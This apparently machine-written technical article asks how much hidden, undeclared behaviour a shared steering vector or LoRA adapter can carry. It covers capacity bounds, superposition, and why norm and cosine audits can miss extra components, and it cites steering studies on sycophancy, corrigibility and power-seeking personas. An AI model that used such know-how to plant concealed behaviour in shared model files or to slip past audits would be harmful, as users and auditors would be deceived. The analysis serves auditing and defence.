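# How much hidden behaviour a single activation direction or low-rank weight change can carry

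## Steering vectors, adapters and what counts as hidden behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. People can change that behaviour, for example to make the model flatter users less or answer like a lawyer, without retraining all the weights. One method that takes little computation is to add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. Another is to add a small correction to the weights, usually in a compressed format called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Both fit in small files, which people share under a label that names one effect. The number of other effects a file can produce, while still producing the labelled one as expected, depends on how much a single vector or small weight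 change can carry.

### From hidden state to steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates by adding its output. d is often between 2,000 and 8,000. The calculations below use 4,096, the value in Meta's smaller Llama models.

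A list of d numbers can be seen as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. Much evidence suggests that models represent many properties of a text, called features, as directions in that space. Examples include being in French or asking for something dangerous. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the hidden state as the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

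If that picture is right, adding a direction to the hidden state should turn the matching property up. The standard recipe for finding the direction comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and wrote each question out twice, once ending with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the letter that shows its opposite. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the hidden state h at the answer letter in one layer, and subtracted. The average of these differences over all N pairs is the steering vector:

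v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

xᵢ⁺ is the version of question i that shows the behaviour, and xᵢ⁻ is the version that shows the opposite. Whatever the two versions share, such as their topic, largely cancels. Steering replaces h with h + αv at every token after the user's prompt, where α is a chosen multiplier. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Steering can have a large effect. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the answer that shows corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from developers) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. The sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect on the same kind of test, where the average probability was 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the vector added. But in free text, a sycophancy vector with α = 2 led the 7-billion-parameter model to endorse a diet of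 nothing but dessert. A vector's label can therefore describe its effect in one test but not in another, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. Larger multipliers also made the text worse, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers, so Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of α.

Other methods include Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, and Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the alternatives and still chooses the mean difference as the simpler, well-supported option.

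### What a LoRA adapter changes

Inside each layer the model multiplies its hidden states by weight matrices. A square matrix at d = 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. The difference between the new matrix and the original is the weight delta. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to restrict the delta to a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

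If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The delta has rank at most r, so it can move the output in at most r independent directions. Typical values of r are 4 and 16. Training changes A and B but not W₀. B starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until it is trained. A constant factor scales the product BA.

In a rank-one delta, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the delta adds b multiplied by the inner product a·x to the output, so the amount of b added depends on how far x points along a. This amount varies from token to token, whereas a steering vector adds the same vector every time.

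| Change at d = 4,096 | Numbers | Size at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 8 KB |
| Rank-one change to one square matrix | 8,192 | 16 KB |
| Rank-16 change to one square matrix | 131,072 | 256 KB |
| Full change to one square matrix | 16,777,216 | 32 MB |

Real adapters usually alter many matrices but are still small. Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices in the attention layers of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, at rank 4. The adapter file was 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the whole model. They report that a rank of one or two can be enough for these matrices, although the full rank is 12,288. A user can compute W₀ + BA once and save only the result. This merged model runs as fast as the original and contains no separate adapter to inspect, though anyone with the original weights can subtract them to recover BA.

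### Files in circulation

The Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). For one model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the study gathered 958 user-uploaded adapters of widely varying rank, after excluding, among others, files without licence information and files whose weights had the wrong shape for their stated base model. Loading such a file takes little skill. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that enabling LoRA in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for such adapters, takes two extra commands, and that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models, also support LoRA.

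Steering vectors, like adapters, can be distributed as files. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, calls them control vectors. Debian's *llama-cli* manual page lists options for loading both adapters and control vectors from files, including several at once, each at a scale the user chooses.

The labels on these files are not very reliable. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a check of 80 public adapters, sampled from search results, against the base model a user might assume they were made for, and six passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66 percent targeted a different base model, and another 18 percent had weights so close to zero that they changed almost nothing. Many of the mismatched files work well on the model they were trained for, so the mismatches suggest confusion rather than concealment. Still, an adapter often won't do what a user expects on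 the model at hand.

### Declared and undeclared effects

The declared effect of a steering vector or adapter is the behaviour named on its label. Any other change it makes to the model's behaviour is an undeclared effect, whether or not its maker intended it. Hidden behaviour is an undeclared effect that the usual checks of the declared effect do not reveal.

This definition does not depend on intent, and many undeclared effects are innocent. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Subtracting these vectors from models that had acquired the traits in training weakened the traits, but could also lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Someone who measured only the trait would have missed that loss, so whether a behaviour is hidden depends on the check as much as on the file. An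 undeclared effect can also be welcome. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) took vectors that another group had released for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and found that they rival purpose-made vectors at changing sycophancy, although nobody had extracted them for that purpose.

Some undeclared effects come from how the vector is built. Panickssery and colleagues observe that hidden states in their format always separate by answer letter, A or B. If A marked the answer showing the behaviour in most of the pairs, the mean difference would include a preference for that letter as well as the behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) sets out a stricter test. The experimenter fixes the vector, layer and strength before trying different ways of encoding the answers, then compares the result with random vectors of the same length.

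Checks of this kind still cover few inputs. Panickssery and colleagues tested each vector on 50 held-out questions, rated some free text, and drew ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 570 in total. If a file changed the model's answer to one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 570 prompts would include an affected prompt only about one time in eighteen, and a single odd answer would be easy to miss.

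### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

A second effect is possible partly because of the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the result in the same way. At d = 4,096, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, which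 puts the angle within one degree of perpendicular.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions very rarely have a large cosine similarity. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution, under which more than 99.7 percent of random pairs have a similarity within 0.047 of zero, three times the typical size. A bound in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) implies that at most 13 billionths of the volume of a ball of radius 1 in that many dimensions lies more than 0.1 from its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

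Suppose a steering vector is the sum of a declared direction and a random direction of the same length. Adding the random direction typically changes the vector's inner product with the declared direction by less than two percent, so a check along the declared direction alone would barely detect it, even though it makes up half of the vector. At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular.

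Real hidden states are less spread out than random vectors. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.99 or more between randomly chosen hidden states in some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 models. The states in such a layer share a large common part, which is mostly removed when one mean is subtracted from another. The study also measures each layer's effective dimension, the number of directions along which real states vary appreciably, which can be smaller than d. If it were 800 in a model with d = 4,096, on average about four fifths of a random direction's squared length would fall outside those 800 dimensions, where the model may or may not respond to a push.

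### Two features in one number

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The overlap causes interference, so reading one feature along its direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

The smallest example stores two features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number. Each feature equals 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This recovers both features correctly when neither is active (h = 0), when only f₁ is active (h = 1) and when only f₂ is active (h = −1). If both are active, h is also 0, so the network wrongly reads both as 0.

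That failure has probability p², so at p = 0.01 it happens once in 10,000 inputs. A network without superposition would store f₁, drop f₂, and be wrong once in 100 inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general expected squared error as 2p² for the shared number and p for the dedicated one, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

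The ReLU is essential because a linear readout (for a longer hidden state, an inner product with one fixed vector) estimates f₁ poorly. The best linear estimate is p + h/2, which for small p is about one half when only f₁ is active and about minus one half when only f₂ is. This leaves half of the variance of f₁ unexplained, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent, as Shi and colleagues point out.

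Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that they learned such opposite pairs on their own once the features became rare enough. They added that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Steering vectors pose a further difficulty because they lack the rarity that makes the example work. A steering vector adds all of its components together at every token, so it is always like an input with several active features. The important quantity is then k, the number of components in the mix. Two opposite components in one dimension cancel out, but 4,096 dimensions leave room for many more components.

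### Four meanings of capacity

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities called capacity in the literature on superposition alone. Anyone checking a file for hidden behaviour needs to ask separately how many directions exist, how many components someone can read back, how many bits the numbers store, and how many conditional rules the change can compute.

Even for the single number h, the answer depends on whether we count directions, features, bits or rules. It has two directions, plus and minus. A ReLU readout recovers two features from it if both are rare, while a linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance. In a 16-bit format, h stores 16 bits, enough for up to 65,536 values, so a shortage of bits did not cause the failure when both features were active. The code h = f₁ + 2f₂ would have kept all four cases distinct as 0, 1, 2 and 3, but reading f₁ would have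 required a more complicated function. The number of rules is zero, because h is a stored value and computes nothing.

With 4,096 numbers, the answers differ more. There are an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, but whether anyone can recover a given one from a sum depends on k and on the method of reading. The format can hold at most 65,536 bits, or 8 KB, about as much as three pages of plain text. Only measurement can show how much of that capacity training uses.

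A conditional rule ties a behaviour to a circumstance, such as answering in verse whenever the user mentions the sea. A steering vector is the same at every token, so if its effect depends on the text, that dependence comes from the rest of the model. A rank-one weight change adds one measurement of its own, a·x, and each further rank can add another. Representing outputs and computing them also have different limits in whole networks. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no functions, the number of dimensions needed to represent n outputs grows only with the logarithm of n, while a network of width m and limited depth can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs.

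## Sharing one vector's length between declared and undeclared effects

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for thousands of separate directions, but all the components of a steering vector share its one length. Adding a component for an undeclared effect therefore shortens the declared one, unless the whole vector grows. If the two components are orthogonal, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the vector, by Pythagoras' theorem.

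### The squared-cosine budget

Let v be a steering vector of length L. Let u₀ be a vector of length 1 in the declared direction, and let u₁ to uₙ be vectors of length 1 for n other behaviours, all perpendicular to u₀ and to one another. We can then write

v = L(c₀u₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ) + r

where cᵢ is the cosine similarity between v and uᵢ, and r is whatever remains of v in directions perpendicular to all of these. The squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up. L² is therefore L²(c₀² + c₁² + … + cₙ²) plus the squared length of r, which cannot be negative. Dividing by L² gives the budget:

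c₀² + c₁² + … + cₙ² ≤ 1

If a unit vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the declared direction, that direction accounts for 0.81 of its squared length and leaves 0.19 for undeclared effects. That is enough for 19 orthogonal components at cosine 0.1, which take up 0.01 each, or two at cosine 0.3, which take up 0.09 each. A single undeclared component could have a cosine of up to √0.19, or about 0.44, making it almost half as long as the declared part. Raising the declared cosine to 0.99 leaves just 0.0199, enough for one component at cosine 0.1.

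The inequality does not depend on the number of dimensions, which limits how many perpendicular directions exist. The vector with 19 small components needs only 20 dimensions, and the other 4,076 do not give it more length to divide among its effects.

The limit of 1 on the sum of squared cosines holds only for perpendicular directions, and real steering directions often overlap. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, extracted directions for four values that an answer about climate might emphasise, such as accuracy or social justice. In Llama 3.2 3B, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. For overlapping directions, the limit is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of their mutual cosines (the Gram matrix), which is about 3.1 here. A vector halfway between the two closest directions has a cosine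 of about 0.97 with both. A near-perfect match with a declared direction therefore does little to rule out a strong match with an undeclared direction close to it.

### Projected length and the multiplier

How far a steering vector moves the hidden state along uᵢ depends on the vector's length as well as its cosine. The shift is αLcᵢ, where α is the multiplier, L is the vector's length and cᵢ is its cosine with uᵢ. Pan and colleagues set their steering strength so that the added vector was about 15 percent as long as the hidden state. At that ratio, a hidden state of length 100 would get a steering vector of length 15, with α = 1. If the vector has cosine 0.9 with the declared direction and 0.3 with each of two undeclared directions, it moves the hidden state 13.5 along the declared direction and 4.5 along each undeclared one.

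Suppose an undeclared behaviour needs a push of 15 to show clearly. If its component has cosine 0.3, a multiplier of 3.33 is enough, but it also raises the declared push to 45 and makes the added vector half as long as the hidden state. A component at cosine 0.1 needs a multiplier of 10, which raises the declared push to 135 and makes the added vector 1.5 times as long as the hidden state. The ratio of the undeclared push to the declared push is cᵢ/c₀ at every multiplier.

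Such large additions damage the text. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. The score for the intended type rose with the multiplier, but the score for fluency and format fell once the multiplier became large. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) varied the share of tokens that received the vector in Gemma 2 2B. Steering a larger share made the text more repetitive and raised its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model.

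However, measuring the declared behaviour does not always reveal an overshoot. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for ten personality traits and had GPT-4.1-mini score the steered answers from 0 to 100. The nervousness score rose from 13.0 without steering to 45.6 at α = 1 and 96.8 at α = 2. The calmness score stayed almost flat, at 96.1, 96.6 and 95.5, because the model was already near the top of the scale without steering. Someone who checked only the calmness score could not tell whether the vector was applied at α = 1 or α = 2.

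Projected length also predicts behaviour imperfectly. The nervousness and carelessness vectors had a cosine of 0.60. If they are of similar length, doubling the nervousness vector pushes the model further along the carelessness direction than the carelessness vector does at α = 1. Yet the doubled nervousness vector raised the carelessness score only from 2.8 to 18.2, while the carelessness vector raised it to 83.8. The rest of a vector evidently matters too, so a large cosine with an undeclared direction is a reason to test for that behaviour but does not prove that it occurs.

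### What checks of norm and cosine reveal

Imagine an auditor who extracts a reference vector for the declared behaviour, finds that it has length 15, and compares it with four files.

| File | Length (norm) | Cosine with reference | Declared push | Length of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 15 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Mixture of the same length | 15 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| Mixture with full declared push | 16.7 | 0.9 | 15 | 7.3 |
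| Mixture at 3.33 times the strength | 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 21.8 |

A check of the norm alone passes the mixture of length 15, like any other vector of that length. A check of the cosine alone cannot distinguish the three mixtures, although the remainder in the last is more than three times as long as in the first. With both numbers, the auditor can compute the remainder's length as L√(1 − c₀²). The file can push at most α times this length along any direction perpendicular to the reference. The auditor still cannot tell whether the remainder is one component at cosine 0.44, nineteen at 0.1, or noise from the examples used to extract the vector. The bound also holds only for the multiplier α that the auditor assumed, and a user may choose another.

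The reference itself may mix several concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired hidden states from two sets of texts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few reusable components. They found that an ordinary mean-difference vector contained several distinct concepts, and that removing selected ones changed the model's behaviour in targeted ways. A file can therefore match its reference exactly and still have more than one effect.

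A low cosine can be just as misleading. Pan and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that detect from the hidden state whether a question involves a given value. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between a value's probe direction and the direction that steered the model towards that value was between 0.01 and 0.09. For three of the four values, it was about as small as the cosine between two random directions. An auditor who used the probe as a reference would therefore find almost no declared component in a steering vector that worked as declared.

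Even a correctly extracted reference can have a low cosine with a vector if the vector's maker has removed unwanted effects. Pan and colleagues' method uses the inverse of the Gram matrix to subtract each vector's overlap with the other named values. If two directions have a cosine of 0.87, the corrected vector has a cosine of only 0.49 with the original declared direction, so it must be about twice as long to produce the same declared push.

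The correction made steering more specific. An AI judge compared the steered and unsteered versions of each answer and decided which emphasized a value more. Pan and colleagues took the rate at which the steered version won on the target value and subtracted its average rate on the other three. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was 5.9 percentage points without the correction and 14.0 with it. With sets of eight and ten values, the uncorrected vectors scored below zero, which means the other values rose more on average than the target did. The corrected vectors scored 9.0 and 6.7.

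### Several behaviours in one vector

The budget allows a vector to hold many components, but a model may not respond to all of them. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, using five behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy, wealth seeking and myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). They extracted a vector for each behaviour from 500 two-choice questions and tuned its layer and multiplier. They then merged the five vectors into one in eight ways: as a sum or a mean, with or without the tuned multipliers, added or subtracted.

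All of the five vectors except sycophancy worked when used alone. Van der Weij and colleagues called merging the vectors "largely unsuccessful". After merging, only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Opposition to immigration tended to move the wrong way, and some merged vectors made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

Some of that loss is arithmetic. If five vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the projection of their mean onto each vector is only a fifth of that vector's length. Their sum keeps the full length in each direction but is √5, or about 2.2, times as long as any one of them. Interference inside the model may have caused the rest of the loss, but the experiment does not separate the two causes. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) similarly object that none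 of the earlier tests traced success or failure to a specific cause, such as the angles between the vectors.

Two behaviours can share a vector with almost no loss when their individual vectors are nearly perpendicular. Feng and colleagues added two such vectors, for inventiveness and nervousness, and applied the sum at one layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

| Vector applied | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
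|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Sum of both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Either label would have been accurate for the summed vector, and a test of the labelled trait would have shown nothing unusual. The small, unintended rise in carelessness equals the sum of the rises under the two separate vectors. In another test, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at α = 1 and varied the compassionate one from −1 to 2. At layer 20, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the extraversion score rose only from 84.2 to 86.1.

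A theorem in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion for two traits. In its model of steering, a constant multiplier can express both traits if their directions are perpendicular, but no multiplier works well for both if the directions oppose each other.

Results get worse with three behaviours. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) summed vectors for one, two or three conversational tones in three models, using the largest multiplier that kept the text coherent each time. Their measure of gain is positive only if every intended tone becomes stronger. The gain was 2.5 to 3.3 for one tone, 0.26 to 1.18 for two, and slightly below zero for three in every model. In separate tests with personality traits such as humour and empathy, the gain for three traits stayed positive but was only 0.06 and 0.11 in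 two of the models.

Ghasemi and colleagues give two geometric reasons. The first is that vectors for different traits can differ in length by a factor of up to 2.8. If two perpendicular vectors differ by that much, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer and 0.34 with the shorter, so it resembles the mixtures in the auditor's table even though nobody chose to favour one trait. The second is that vectors can partly oppose each other. The vectors for concise and expert answers had a cosine of −0.45, so adding them at equal length would reduce the push along each by 45 percent.

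### Separate layers as an alternative

Van der Weij and colleagues had more success when they added the five vectors separately, one at each layer from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as when each was steered alone, but the effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable. The behaviours no longer have to share one vector's length, but the vectors' effects still accumulate in later layers because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives.

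Later comparisons give this approach mixed support. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing traits, such as rhyme or a formal tone, and combined them in several ways. When they steered for two traits at once, trait expression fell considerably with every method. The losses below are in points on a 100-point scale, relative to steering for one trait.

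| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: loss | Coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: loss | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Mean of tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The first three methods overlap, since two of them use separate layers when the traits work best at different layers. Subbiah and colleagues had also tuned each vector to the strongest setting that kept average coherence at 75 or more, which left little room to add a second vector at full strength. With four traits, most methods expressed none of them on average. The equal-length means became more coherent as traits were added, probably because the length of the mean of n perpendicular vectors shrinks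 in proportion to 1/√n. Each trait's share shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a persona's score rises per unit of multiplier. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the average of four vectors for personas related to AI risk, such as power seeking, gave slopes between −0.001 and 0.026. Applying the vectors at separate, fixed layers gave slopes between 0.039 and 0.216. In Mistral 7B, separate layers did worse than the averaged vector for three of the four personas. The paper attributes the averaged vector's flat slopes to destructive interference, but averaging four vectors also cuts each one's contribution to a quarter, which must explain part of the difference.

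In another of their experiments, a single vector did much better. For three other personas in Llama, they used vectors optimised directly to change the model's answers. The average of the three vectors had slopes of 1.376 for making things up and 0.731 for sycophancy, compared with 1.518 and 0.726 when the vectors were applied at separate layers. Only the slope for the third persona, "evil", fell by more than half. Their own method, which chooses layers anew for each token, did best in 21 of 28 comparisons, but most of its advantage came from an averaged vector that it adds at every layer while the model reads the prompt.

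In Pan and colleagues' test of specificity, steering at separate layers scored 1.5 points, below the 5.9 for uncorrected steering at one layer. Kang and colleagues had better results with vectors for language, brevity and weaker refusal in four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They applied each vector at its own best layer, but brevity and refusal had the same best layer, so the test of all three summed those two into a single vector. The three-way combination worked better than written instructions in every model, although its results varied more between languages than they did with two vectors. The three directions were nearly perpendicular to one another.

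The newer tests narrow the 2024 result. Simply adding vectors can work for two behaviours with well-separated directions, and occasionally for three, but it usually fails when several behaviours must all appear strongly. Moving the vectors to separate layers does not reliably fix this. An undeclared effect can be much weaker than the declared one and still matter, but none of these experiments measured how weak a component can be and still change behaviour.

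A single vector may be able to produce two traits together even when the sum of their separate vectors fails to. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) points out that combinations of single-trait vectors cover only a small part of the activation space, and that the best direction for two traits together may lie outside that part. The study therefore extracts directions for pairs of traits from examples that show both, and examines whether the single-trait vectors can account for them.

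## How many components can be read back from one vector

The tests above combined at most five behaviours in one vector, and the results were usually poor with three or more. But a vector of 4,096 numbers can contain many more components and still allow a reader to identify them. The number that can be identified depends mainly on the reading method and on whether the reader needs a guarantee for every combination or only for most.

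Suppose a reader has a dictionary of m candidate directions, a₁ to aₘ, each of length 1. The vector is a weighted sum of at most k of them:

y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

At most k of the coefficients zᵢ are nonzero, and each lies between −1 and 1. Reading back a component means estimating its coefficient from y. The estimate may come from a later layer of the model or from an auditor who has the file. The results below assume that the layer or auditor already has the dictionary.

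### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. A large dictionary needs many directions that are all nearly perpendicular to one another, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, count them with a standard argument. Give each candidate d coordinates, and let a coin flip decide whether each coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d. Every such vector has length 1, and the cosine between two of them is an average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of this kind, gives

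P(|cosine| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair exceeds μ is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). If this number is less than 1, some sequence of coin flips produces no bad pair, and a suitable dictionary exists. Solving for m shows that its size can reach about

m = exp(dμ²/4)

At d = 4,096 this allows about 28,000 directions with no cosine above 0.1, and about 6 × 10²⁷ with none above 0.25.

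There is also a limit in the other direction, called the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues derive from the Gram matrix. This m × m table of mutual cosines has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues differ from zero, and the sum of their squares is at least m²/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared cosines in the table. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives an average squared cosine of at least

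(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

The largest cosine between any two directions must be at least the square root of the minimum average squared cosine. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, that square root is 0.0156, almost exactly the root-mean-square cosine of 1/64 between random directions. No arrangement of a large dictionary can therefore have noticeably less overlap on average than a random one.

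Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the same floor applies when each candidate has its own readout vector instead of being read with its dictionary direction. As long as each vector gives a reading of 1 when its component is present alone at full strength, the average squared response to the other candidates cannot fall below the Welch value.

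### From pairs of directions to sums

A sum of directions may be unreadable even when every pair overlaps only slightly. The inner product of y with aᵢ is zᵢ plus an error from every other component present. When all cosines are below μ, up to k errors add up to less than kμ.

Suppose the reader accepts a total error of up to 0.5, which is just enough to tell an absent component (0) from one at full strength (1). The guarantee then requires μ = 0.5/k. Because the exponent depends on μ², the size of the dictionary falls very quickly as k grows.

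| Components present (k) | Largest cosine allowed | Candidates the random construction guarantees at d = 4,096 | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 2 × 10¹² | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 8.9 million | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 28,000 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 1,200 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 13 | 0.05 |

With six or more components, the construction guarantees fewer candidates than a set of 4,096 perpendicular directions, which do not interfere with each other. With ten components, it guarantees only 13.

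This collapse comes from using random signs, and a more regular set of directions avoids it. One such set combines the 4,096 coordinate axes with the 4,096 rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square array of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Scaled to length 1, each row has entries of ±1/64, so its cosine with every axis is ±1/64. These 8,192 directions keep the error below 0.5 for any combination of up to 31 components. There is no known reason for a trained network to arrange its directions this way.

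The last column of the table shows that the error is usually much smaller than the guarantee allows. The errors from different components usually have different signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to √k. For ten components, the sum is typically √(10/4,096), or about 0.05, which is a tenth of the error the guarantee allows.

### One linear readout for every combination

Garg and colleagues prove bounds on how many dimensions a model needs for a fixed linear readout to recover every feature. The error must stay below ε for all m features at once, whichever k of them are active and whatever their coefficients between −1 and 1. On the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

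The first half is the calculation above. Setting μ = ε/k in the random construction gives a dimension of about 4k² ln(m)/ε². So for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when they are read linearly.

The second half has to cover every dictionary and every set of readout vectors. Garg and colleagues consider the m × m table of how strongly each readout responds to each component. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d because the dictionary and readout vectors have only d coordinates. A theorem by Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere has high rank. So if d is too small, any group of m/(4k + 1) components must include two that interfere by more than ε/k.

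Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then shows that there are enough such pairs for at least one readout to respond this strongly to 2k different components. At least k of those responses have the same sign. If k components with same-sign responses are present at full strength and no others are, the errors they cause add up to more than ε, which breaks the guarantee.

The lower bound contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no figure for 4,096 dimensions, but Borobia and colleagues' theorem sets a minimum that can be calculated. With a million candidates, at least one readout responds to the others with an average square of about 1/4,096. If the coefficients have matching signs, its k largest responses add up to at least about k/64, which reaches 0.5 at k = 32. No linear readout calibrated in this way can therefore work for every combination of more than about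 32 components from a million.

The requirement grows at the same rate even with a bias and a ReLU after the linear readout. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for the easier task of deciding whether each feature is on or off. The ReLU in the earlier two-feature example worked only because the features were rarely active together.

Their analysis also distinguishes the representation vector, which a component adds to the hidden state, from the probe vector, which is used to read that component back. People often treat the two as the same direction. To read a component accurately, its probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other components' representation vectors, but it need not point the same way as its own. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which every component remains readable even though all the representation vectors can have cosines of about 0.9 with one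 another and each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own representation vector.

This could explain why Pan and colleagues found probe directions almost perpendicular to the steering directions for the same values. However, the construction requires long vectors. If both kinds of vector have length 1 and the error is small, a component's two directions must be nearly the same.

### One linear readout for a typical combination

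Most readers do not need a guarantee for every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of k active features and studies how often the readings are wrong when the dictionary directions are random. The coefficients can have any values between −1 and 1, as long as they do not depend on the directions.

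Each of the k components then contributes an error with a variance of at most 1/d, so the total error has a variance of at most k/d. The chance that a given reading is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). Multiplying by m covers all the candidates at once. To keep the chance of any failure below δ, it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The required dimension grows with the number of components, k, instead of k². At d = 4,096, with an error limit of 0.5 and a one percent chance of failure, ten components can be read back from a dictionary of almost 10²⁰ candidates. The guarantee for every combination allowed a dictionary of only 13 candidates. With a million candidates, the formula allows 26 components.

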